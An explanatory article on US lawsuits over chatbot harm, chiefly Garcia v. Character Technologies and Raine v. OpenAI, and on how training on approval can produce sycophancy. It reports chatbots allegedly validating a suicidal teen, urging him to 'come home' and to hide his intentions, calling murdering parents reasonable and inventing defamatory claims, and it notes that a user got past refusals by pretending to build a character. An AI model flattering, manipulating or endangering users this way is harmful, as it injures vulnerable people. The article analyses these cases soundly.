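# Lawsuits over chatbot harm, and the argument that corporate control of information is AI's main danger

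## How chatbots work on their users, and the law that applies when someone is hurt

A chatbot is a product that answers in conversation, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. A company builds it on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Some companies, such as Character.AI, offer companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Since 2024 a growing number of families have sued the makers, alleging that conversations with these products led to a relative's delusions, suicide or killing. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes the case as the first lawsuit by a US state against the company.

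The lawsuits raise the question of who is responsible for an injury linked to a chatbot. Behind them is the larger question of what AI's main danger is. Some writers hold that it is the power of a few companies over what people are told and how they reason, rather than loss of control, meaning AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. Both questions depend on how much of a chatbot's answer its maker decides.

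### Where the company's choices enter

The company makes its largest choices before anyone uses the chatbot. It picks the text the base model learns from, then trains that model on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next, it has the model write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to favor answers like those that scored high. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the score combines signals of whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The company chooses these signals and how much each one counts, and those choices shape how the chatbot responds to users.

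The system prompt is a set of instructions from the operator, usually hidden, that the chatbot reads before the user's message. A company can change it for everyone in an afternoon, without retraining the model. Anthropic publishes some of its prompts, and the programmer Simon Willison tracks the changes. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) found new instructions for Claude Fable 5.1 to refuse song lyrics, keep answers short and avoid the word "genuinely". An automated summary that Willison posts alongside also lists the deletion of explicit rules against fostering dependence, including one against inviting the user to keep talking. Outsiders can check only part of this. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search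 off.

A chatbot with memory can answer the same question differently for different users. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the things ChatGPT can draw on. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects advice. They had 38 American college students use a study chatbot for two weeks, gave the chat histories to five models, and counted how often each model found no fault with a person describing a personal dispute. A memory profile distilled from the student's chats raised that rate by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. The sample is small and the companies have since replaced these models, but the GPT 5.1 result suggests that a model can use memory without siding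 more often with a familiar user.

Companies also write rules on what their chatbots should refuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) ranks the company's hard rules above instructions from developers and users, and places defaults that users may change below those instructions. OpenAI also commits not to tune answers for revenue, or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. These are the company's own promises, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully match the document.

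Nobody has shown whether a chatbot protects a suicidal user better by ending the conversation or by continuing it. Anthropic lets Claude end persistently abusive conversations, but directs it not to when the user may be at imminent risk of self-harm or of harming others, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025). Parents who sued OpenAI in November 2025 take nearly the opposite view. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the safer designs they say OpenAI could have used include truly refusing or ending conversations about self-harm.

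### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in late April 2025. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Its training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the users who tried the new version liked it, the release checks included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. Within days it edited the system prompt as a stopgap and restored the earlier model.

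Why would approval do this? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human ratings.) People compare pairs of answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the company tunes the chatbot toward high predicted scores while keeping it close to its starting point. In the idealised case the tuned chatbot gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

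$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before tuning, $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is how hard the company pushes. Say a user states a false belief and the untuned model agrees half the time. If agreeing answers all score one point more than corrections, then at $\beta = 1$ the odds of agreement grow by a factor of about 2.7, and the model agrees 73% of the time. If corrections score one point more, agreement falls to 27%. So the procedure has no built-in taste for flattery. It magnifies whatever the raters lean toward.

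Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favor agreeing with users or correcting them. They wrote prompts containing a user's mistake, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the top-scoring answer from larger batches raised sycophancy on those prompts and lowered it on the rest. They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, as happens with a thumbs-up button.

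There is good evidence that preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage in three small open models. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, every model already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy it would show afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These results conflict less than they seem to with the view that preference training encourages sycophancy, since a reward that favours agreement on a third of prompts and correction on the others could raise or lower the total. Yang and colleagues also concede that larger models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so human approval may have influenced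 the small models indirectly. Sycophancy can also pass from other models during preference training. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that a student model's sycophancy tracked the difference between the two teacher models whose answers it learned to rank, even on neutral data.

The dispute matters less for responsibility than one might expect, because the company selects the fine-tuning examples and decides whether a thumbs-up counts in training.

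### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most of these suits are brought under state law, which varies, but the main claims are similar in every state. The person suing (the plaintiff) generally has to show that each element of a claim is more likely true than not.

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took every care. A design defect is a flaw in the plan of the product rather than a fault in one copy. Under one common test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under another, the jury weighs the design's risks against its benefits and considers whether a safer alternative was feasible. According to McGuireWoods, the parents in the November 2025 suit plead both. They also claim failure to warn, which requires that the company knew or should have known of the danger and that a warning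 would have made a difference. They allege that a warning about psychological dependence would have made their son more sceptical and prompted him to seek human help.

Some lawyers doubt that design-defect law fits language models because, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains, engineers often cannot trace a particular answer to a specific piece of programming. OpenAI's account of April 2025 weakens this objection. Although the company could not explain every flattering sentence, it could name the training changes it believed had caused the flattery, and it had a less sycophantic version ready to restore.

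Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and an injury that the breach caused. The focus is on the company's conduct, including what it tested, what it knew, and what it skipped. Companies tend to dispute the duty. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in a suit over a mass shooting, argued that it could not have known what the user planned and had no duty to warn.

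A wrongful-death claim lets close relatives recover their own losses from a death, but they must still prove an underlying wrong, such as negligence or a defective design. The estate can usually also bring a "survival" claim for what the dead person could have sued over. Consumer-protection statutes forbid unfair or deceptive business practices, so these cases centre on what the company sold and what it told its customers. An attorney general can often bring one without proving that the product injured a particular person. Private plaintiffs may gain less from these statutes. California's unfair-competition law, for example, lets them recover lost money or obtain a court order, but not compensation for an injury.

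Causation is probably the hardest element to prove in the injury cases. Plaintiffs must show both that a chatbot like this can cause this kind of harm, which lawyers call general causation, and that it did so to this person, which they call specific causation. General causation usually requires experts and research. A laboratory finding that models agree too readily is not enough, because plaintiffs must also show that the agreement makes people ill or suicidal. For specific causation, they have a written record of every exchange, which is rare in injury cases. But no one can tell from that record what the person would have done without the chatbot, and many users were already unwell when they began. Plaintiffs must also connect the injury to the defect and not just to the product, so a design claim fails if the user would have suffered the same injury with the safer design. When the user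 died by suicide, courts have traditionally treated the death as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation back to the defendant, with exceptions that differ by state.

### The three usual defences

Companies first argue that a chatbot is a service, while strict product liability covers products. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its court filings, according to National Law Review. In suits over social media, judges have often set the label aside and looked at how the disputed feature functions. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes this approach as spreading to AI. Even if a company won this argument completely, it would still face claims for negligence and deceptive practices.

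The speech defence reaches further, because the First Amendment restrains government and a court's award of damages counts as government action. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, Tone (2026) describes two foragers who in 1988 trusted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate what it identified as safe, and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost. The federal appeals court held in 1991 that product liability does not extend to the ideas in a book, though it accepted that aeronautical charts, which pilots use as tools, can be products. A chatbot resembles both, since it conveys ideas and people use it as a tool.

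Free-speech lawyers fear the consequences of leaving chatbot output unprotected. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that users have a right to receive the output, and that without that right a government could dictate which political views chatbots may express. The law scholar Eugene Volokh pointed out that *Romeo and Juliet* romanticises teenage suicide and said that juries should not punish such work. Mary Anne Franks, also a law professor, answered that output can be speech and still be unprotected, as threats and incitement are. Matthew Bergman, who represents families suing Character.AI, denies that it is speech at all, because the model performs statistical correlation and, once built, is "on its own". His argument creates a difficulty for plaintiffs, who elsewhere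 need to show that the company shaped what the model says.

The companies also have a problem with Section 230, a 1996 statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. It protects a forum when a member posts a libel. But a chatbot's sentences come from the company's own model, shaped by training and instructions the company chose, and the statute counts anyone who helps create or develop content as a provider of it. The more firmly a company insists that the output is its own protected expression, the harder it becomes to attribute that output to someone else. A company can reduce this conflict by relying on users' right to receive speech. Section 230 should offer stronger protection where a chatbot merely reproduces another person's text. As of October 2025, no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated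 content, according to Fortune (2025), and no defendant had yet raised it in the chatbot cases that Bloomberg Government surveyed.

### What surviving a motion to dismiss means

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff states the alleged facts and the legal claims. The defendant usually responds first by asking the judge to dismiss the case because the claims fail in law even if every alleged fact is true. This request is called a motion to dismiss, or a demurrer in California's state courts. In ruling on it, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and hears no witnesses. A federal court in Florida first considered the product and speech arguments on this basis in Garcia v. Character Technologies.

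If the plaintiff survives the motion, the judge has accepted that the law could provide a remedy if the plaintiff's account is true. Rinkerman stresses that such a ruling does not decide whether the account is true or whether the claim will succeed. One trial judge's view also does not bind other courts. The ruling still has a large practical effect because the case moves to discovery, where each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. National Law Review expects plaintiffs to seek internal safety evaluations, records of adversarial testing and messages about release plans.

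After discovery, the defendant can ask for summary judgment, which ends the case if the evidence leaves no real factual dispute for a jury. Judges also decide around this time whether the experts' methods are sound enough for a jury to hear, and a plaintiff whose causation expert is excluded usually loses the case. Trial and appeal come after these rulings. The parties can settle at any stage, and a settlement leaves the allegations neither proved nor refuted.

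## Garcia v. Character Technologies: whether a chatbot is a product or speech

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14, and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, along with its two founders and Google. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project represented her in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al* (2025). In the court's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway recounted Garcia's allegations, which no jury ever heard, and assumed they were true in order to rule on the motions to dismiss.

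Garcia alleges that Sewell talked mostly with characters modelled on *Game of Thrones*, sometimes romantically or sexually. Another character presented itself as a licensed therapist. Within a couple of months, she says, he was addicted to the app. He left the school basketball team, spent more time alone in his room, and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character Daenerys Targaryen. A human therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In late February his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the Daenerys character what it would say if he came home to it right away. The character urged him to, and he died that day.

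Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, built a conversational model called LaMDA while working at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it, but Google refused on safety and fairness grounds, and they left to start their own company. In August 2024 Google rehired both in a $2.7 billion deal that also gave it a licence to Character Technologies' model.

Character Technologies moved to dismiss on 24 January 2025, as Garcia (2025) notes in her testimony to the US Senate. Conway heard argument in April, and the court filed her order on 21 May.

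### Is the output speech?

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. They relied on users' right to receive what the characters write, rather than the company's own right to speak. Courts normally don't let litigants assert other people's rights, but they make exceptions for sellers. Conway cited a case in which a beer vendor challenged, on behalf of its male customers, an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. Garcia's suit would restrict what Character.AI's users could get, so Conway let the company assert their rights.

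A right to receive speech helps the company only if the chatbot's output is speech. The company compared its characters to characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which courts protect. Conway replied that it had to explain *how* a chatbot resembles those things. The Supreme Court protects games because they communicate ideas, and it protects a platform's selection of posts because the selection is itself expressive. In her view, the company never explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are expressive in either way. She was therefore "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage".

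Conway left open whether the chatbot's outputs are protected speech, and the company could have raised the question again once there was evidence about how the model produces its replies. People on both sides have read more into her ruling than she wrote. Garcia's lawyers, for example, announced in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the outputs "are not protected speech".

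### The app as a product

Garcia's strict-liability claims could succeed only if Character.AI counted as a product. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, as in the case of the poisoned mushroom foragers, but they sometimes distinguish ideas from the medium that conveys them. Conway drew on a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the Lyft app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the alleged fault lay in the app itself, not in any idea it conveyed.

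Garcia's complaint covers both what the characters said and how the app was designed. She objects to the sexual conversations and to what characters said about suicide. She also objects that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters programmed with human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway let the product claims proceed only so far as they arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

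On this reasoning, the product ruling doesn't depend on the speech ruling, so a claim about missing age checks could go ahead even if all of a character's output is protected speech. Some scholars would prefer that courts not apply strict liability to AI at all. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who argues that strict liability compensates visible harm while discouraging systems whose larger benefits are harder to see.

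Most of the other claims survived too. Conway rejected the argument that the company had taken charge of Sewell as a hospital takes charge of a patient, but she allowed the negligence claim under a broader Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take care. The deceptive-practices claim survived because Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that Sewell believed it. Conway also let Garcia pursue a claim that the defendants had unjustly profited from Sewell's subscription fees and personal data.

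The judge permanently dismissed one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for this claim, and everything here happened through a screen. The conduct must also be aimed at the person suing or happen in that person's presence, and Garcia had not known what the app was doing.

### Google and the founders

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI, but Judge Conway kept the company in the case on two theories. Both rest on allegations that never went to trial.

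Under the first theory, the maker of a component is liable if it takes a substantial part in building the component into a product and this makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the product would not have existed without Google's cloud services and specialised chips. Alleging only that Character Technologies used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not have been enough.

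The second theory was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong. Garcia relied on Google's researchers, who had warned that people might ascribe too much meaning to a language model's text. Conway accepted that such reports, if Garcia's account of them was right, could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. She also distinguished the case from a Supreme Court decision that cleared Twitter of aiding terrorists who used its site. Twitter had offered them the same services as everyone else, while Google, according to Garcia, had tailored its services to one customer's needs. A drawback of this theory is that it makes a company's internal safety research useful as evidence against it.

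The founders remained defendants only provisionally. They were not Florida residents, and Garcia conceded that the usual rules gave the court no power over them. She argued instead that the company was their alter ego, a shell they had used for an improper purpose. Conway denied their motion to dismiss but allowed them to refile it after 90 days, to give Garcia time to collect evidence.

### The case against the ruling

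Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, and civil-liberties groups supported it. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed a joint brief (CDT and EFF, *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2025), and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, made its own filing. FIRE (2025) argued that arranging words into intelligible messages is among the clearest examples of speech, whoever the speaker is. It also argued that developers express themselves when they choose training material and tune the model, and that users do so when they prompt it.

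The critics' best precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and the player's interaction with the game world, and that this "suffices to confer First Amendment protection". He added that a state may protect children from harm but has no general power to decide which ideas they encounter. Character.AI also offers characters, dialogue and interaction, and the *Game of Thrones* characters come from novels and a television series, which are clearly speech.

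The comparison between video games and chatbots is inexact. California had already conceded that games are speech, so the Court did not need to ask where a game's ideas come from. People also write a game's script, whereas no employee of Character Technologies chose the words that the Daenerys character sent to Sewell.

Conway took this framing from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, a 2024 U.S. Supreme Court case about how social media sites select posts. Barrett imagined managers who decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them. The First Amendment protects that, she wrote, because the algorithm carries out a choice people made. Then she imagined owners who ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave a language model to work out what is hateful. She left open whether any human has made an expressive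 choice in that case. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second example.

FIRE replies that Barrett wrote only for herself, asked about facts that were not before the Court, and said only that the answer "might" differ. It adds that no developer simply cedes control to the AI, since people select the training material and correct the results. This argument has some merit, because OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update showed that a company's training choices can change the manner of a chatbot's answers generally. But influencing the manner of answers is different from intending to say a particular sentence. Garcia's complaint complicated her position on this point by alleging that the defendants control all the characters, and FIRE quoted that allegation against her.

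*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes a better objection. Conway had agreed to consider users' rights to receive speech, while Barrett was writing about whether a platform's owners make editorial choices when they remove other people's posts. If the right belongs to the listener, it is unclear why a human speaker's choice should decide the matter. When Conway let the company assert its users' rights, she cited Scalia's remark that the First Amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers". A few pages later she looked for a human speaker, and she did not reconcile the two passages. The critics have the stronger argument on this point.

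They also have reason to share Becca Branum's fear that a government could dictate the political views chatbots express if their output were not speech at all. FIRE gives the example of an order to leave the Tuskegee Airmen out of American history. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) likewise urges courts to treat chatbot output as expressive and compares the alarm over chatbots to past panics about new media.

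Even so, calling the output speech would not by itself defeat Garcia's claims. FIRE disagrees, citing decades of decisions in which courts refused to hold broadcasters, publishers and game makers liable for how audiences reacted. In 1979, for example, a federal court in Florida rejected a claim that a boy had become addicted to violent television and then copied it. These precedents are the greatest threat to plaintiffs' claims. The obvious reply is that a broadcaster sends the same programme to everyone, whereas a companion chatbot writes to one child and adjusts to his replies. No court has yet ruled on whether that difference is enough.

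### What the libel cases add

FIRE also argued that people are already suing AI companies for defamation, and that a chatbot cannot defame anyone unless its output is speech. The logic is sound, but the two leading cases don't settle the point.

In the first, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and it wrote that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes his suit as apparently the first over defamation by a chatbot. OpenAI won at summary judgment, after discovery, on 19 May 2025, two days before the Florida court filed Conway's order. The Georgia judge gave three independent reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. One was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken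 the output as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) cites ChatGPT's warnings that it can be inaccurate and the journalist's admission that he had not believed the output. The law professor Eric Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the judge also refused to hold a company liable for every falsehood merely because its model makes things up.

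The other case is the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google. He alleges that Google's chatbots invented sexual-assault accusations and a criminal record for him, and kept doing so after he complained. According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, a Google spokesman said the issues mostly concerned errors in its Bard chatbot that the company had dealt with in 2023. But Starbuck says the 22 outputs he is suing over all date from August to October 2025.

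The Delaware judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused on 24 July to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. In Delaware, a suit survives a motion to dismiss if the plaintiff could conceivably win, a lower bar than the federal test of plausibility that Conway applied. Google assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams took no position on that.

Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, citing the chatbot itself as his source. This is thin evidence, because by his own account the chatbot routinely makes things up. Claims Journal reports that Adams declined to dismiss the theory before discovery.

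The libel cases do show that a company can be sued over its chatbot's words even if those words are speech. Libel law punishes speech, within limits set by the Supreme Court. A public figure, for example, has to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Starbuck is suing over the words themselves, whereas Garcia's product claims could succeed only if they did not depend on the words.

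### An age check against a character's reply

Two of Garcia's complaints, that the app did not confirm Sewell's age and that a character urged him to come home, show how that separation might have worked in front of a jury. The age check falls on the product side of Conway's line. The company could have added one without changing anything the characters write, and jurors could decide whether it should have done so without reading any conversations. The character's reply falls outside the product side. To judge it, jurors would have to decide what the words meant and what a boy in distress took them to mean.

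FIRE doubts that a chatbot's design can be separated from its content. It cites Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard, a case about video games in which a federal judge in Illinois rejected the argument that the makers could fix "defective features" without changing the content. The judge compared this to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers, on the theory that moving a chapter heading changes nothing in the book. The comparison weakens some of Garcia's examples. The company may have programmed a character to stutter or insist that it is a real person, but these habits reach the user as words. Conway counted the mannerisms as design and did not say why. The comparison is much weaker against age checks, since checking a user's age doesn't change the content.

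The age-check claim has a different weakness, which is causation. By Garcia's own account, the app was rated suitable for children 12 and over until August 2024, so a working age check would have let in Sewell, who was 14. To win on this claim, she would have had to show that the company should also have given 14-year-olds a different version of the app, and that this version would have saved him. If it differed in what the characters were allowed to say, her claim would rest on the ideas and expressions that Conway had excluded. A version that limited minors' time or gave them no open-ended chat would avoid this problem.

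### The ban and the settlement

Character.AI later chose the most drastic of these options. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that on 29 October 2025 the company announced it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and introduce a new system for estimating users' ages. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the change affected about 10% of its 20 million users. The company said that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

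That wording fits Garcia's theory because it locates the danger in the format rather than in any particular reply. But it isn't an admission, because the company was passing on other people's questions. American rules of evidence also generally stop a plaintiff from using a later safety measure to prove that the earlier product was defective.

The ban also depends on the company knowing who is under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about this the day after the announcement, though child-safety advocates praised the move. Lawyers for the families were also concerned about what would happen to teenagers who depended on a character and suddenly lost it.

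In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and related ones brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. One of the related suits alleged that a chatbot told a 17-year-old that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the parties did not disclose the terms and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. JURIST reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case.

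No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. Nobody established what Google knew, or whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the founders. Conway seemed to want a fuller record on the speech question but never got one, and no appeals court reviewed her ruling on it. Goldman, who had covered that ruling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins of this kind may give plaintiffs false hope. Her order also leaves OpenAI free to argue before other judges that ChatGPT is a service, not a product.

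## Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, at age 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, found the conversations when they searched his devices, and on 26 August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls it the first suit of its kind against the company. The Tech Justice Law Project, which also represented Garcia, prepared the lawsuit with the law firm Edelson and drew heavily on the Character.AI case.

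The Raines have a harder case than Garcia had in one respect. Character.AI sells invented companions, whereas OpenAI markets ChatGPT as a general assistant, so the Raines have to show that OpenAI gave it the qualities of a companion.

### What the Raines say is wrong with GPT-4o

In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant within months, gave him information about suicide methods and urged him to hide his intentions from his family. They also allege that when he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". No court has tested these allegations.

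The Raines blame several features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. OpenAI turned on its memory by default, and they say the details it stored about Adam's beliefs and moods shaped later replies. The model wrote like a sympathetic person, with phrases such as "I understand". It validated what he said even in a crisis and kept offering to talk more. By March 2025, they allege, Adam was spending 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, and at the peak he and the chatbot exchanged more than 650 messages a day.

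Most of these features are useful to most people. Memory helps a student who returns to the same chemistry course, and few users want a cold chatbot. Under California's risk-benefit test, a jury would have to weigh the danger to suicidal teenagers against the features' value to everyone else. The Raines have a stronger argument for a narrower change, stopping the conversation when it turns to suicide, because ordinary users would lose little.

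They say OpenAI had all the information it needed to do this. Its moderation software allegedly scored every message and flagged 377 of them for self-harm, 23 with more than 90% confidence. The number of flagged messages per week rose from two or three in December to more than 20 in April, yet OpenAI never ended a conversation or alerted Adam's parents. The Raines filed before discovery, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had these scores at the time or someone produced them later by running the chats through its public moderation tool. An image that Adam uploaded on his last day scored 0%, which suggests that the detector was also unreliable.

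In the complaint, the Raines also argue that OpenAI could have ended conversations about self-harm in the same way that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books. But their examples show the model declining a request, and one refusal ends with an offer to help with something else. The examples are good evidence that OpenAI could have made the model refuse to give information about suicide methods, but much weaker evidence that the company had a working way to end a conversation.

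eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that a member of OpenAI's safety team told the *New York Times* why ChatGPT doesn't end conversations when users mention suicide. These users find a sudden cut-off jarring, the team member said, so the company trained ChatGPT to keep talking and point them to helplines. That account helps the Raines, who need to prove that OpenAI chose to let such conversations continue and didn't simply overlook the need to stop them, but it also gives jurors a reason to think the decision was sensible.

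The Raines also argue that the company's written rules are contradictory. OpenAI's Model Spec told ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions" and, they allege, not to ask users what they meant. If so, a user could get past a refusal by giving a harmless reason. The parents say Adam did this easily, for example by pretending he was "building a character", according to the NBC News report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

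The Raines' account of the safety testing is more dramatic but less closely connected to Adam's death. Altman allegedly moved the launch of GPT-4o up to 13 May 2024, a day before Google was due to present a new model, which cut months of planned evaluation to a week. He also allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behaviour. The Raines rely on press reports and remarks by OpenAI employees. But the team that described the process as "squeezed" evaluates catastrophic risks, so giving it more time might not have exposed a problem with how the model responded to suicidal teenagers. OpenAI also had eleven months between the launch and Adam's death to fix whatever the tests had missed.

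The kind of test probably matters more than the number of days. In August 2025 OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5, a safety report that accompanies a new model. The Raines point out that on requests for self-harm instructions, it shows the older GPT-4o scoring 100% when each test was a single question and 73.5% when each was a conversation of several turns. The conversation tests may have been harder in other ways, but Adam used ChatGPT in long conversations. His parents infer that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single questions when it judged GPT-4o safe, and discovery could confirm or refute this.

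### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy and said a full reading of the chats shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT". Adam had told the chatbot that he had risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to the filing, he told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

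The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Raines accept that ChatGPT gave Adam helpline numbers. They allege that it also answered his questions, and that the referrals made it look safer than it was. A transcript could contain both 100 referrals and many harmful replies, and jurors would have to read it to decide which mattered more.

OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. If the full record plainly favoured the company, one would expect the family to keep more of it sealed.

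Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are OpenAI's best argument on causation, because they make it harder for his parents to show that he would have lived if the chatbot had been safer. They do not settle the question, since the test in California is whether a defect was a substantial factor in the death, and a death can have more than one.

OpenAI's reliance on its terms of use looks weaker. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the filing's list of possible causes, including "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager's suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* (Davies, 2025) reports that the company argued Adam should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent or bypassed its protective measures. The terms also forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and contain a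 clause limiting OpenAI's liability.

Misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only if it was unforeseeable. A company that bans using its chatbot for suicide has evidently foreseen that some people will use it that way. The age rule has a similar problem, because the Raines allege that OpenAI did nothing to verify ages and that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16. California also lets minors disown most contracts. The bypassing argument is stronger, because a jury can divide fault between a company and a user who evaded its safeguards, which would reduce the damages.

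### What the April 2025 update proves

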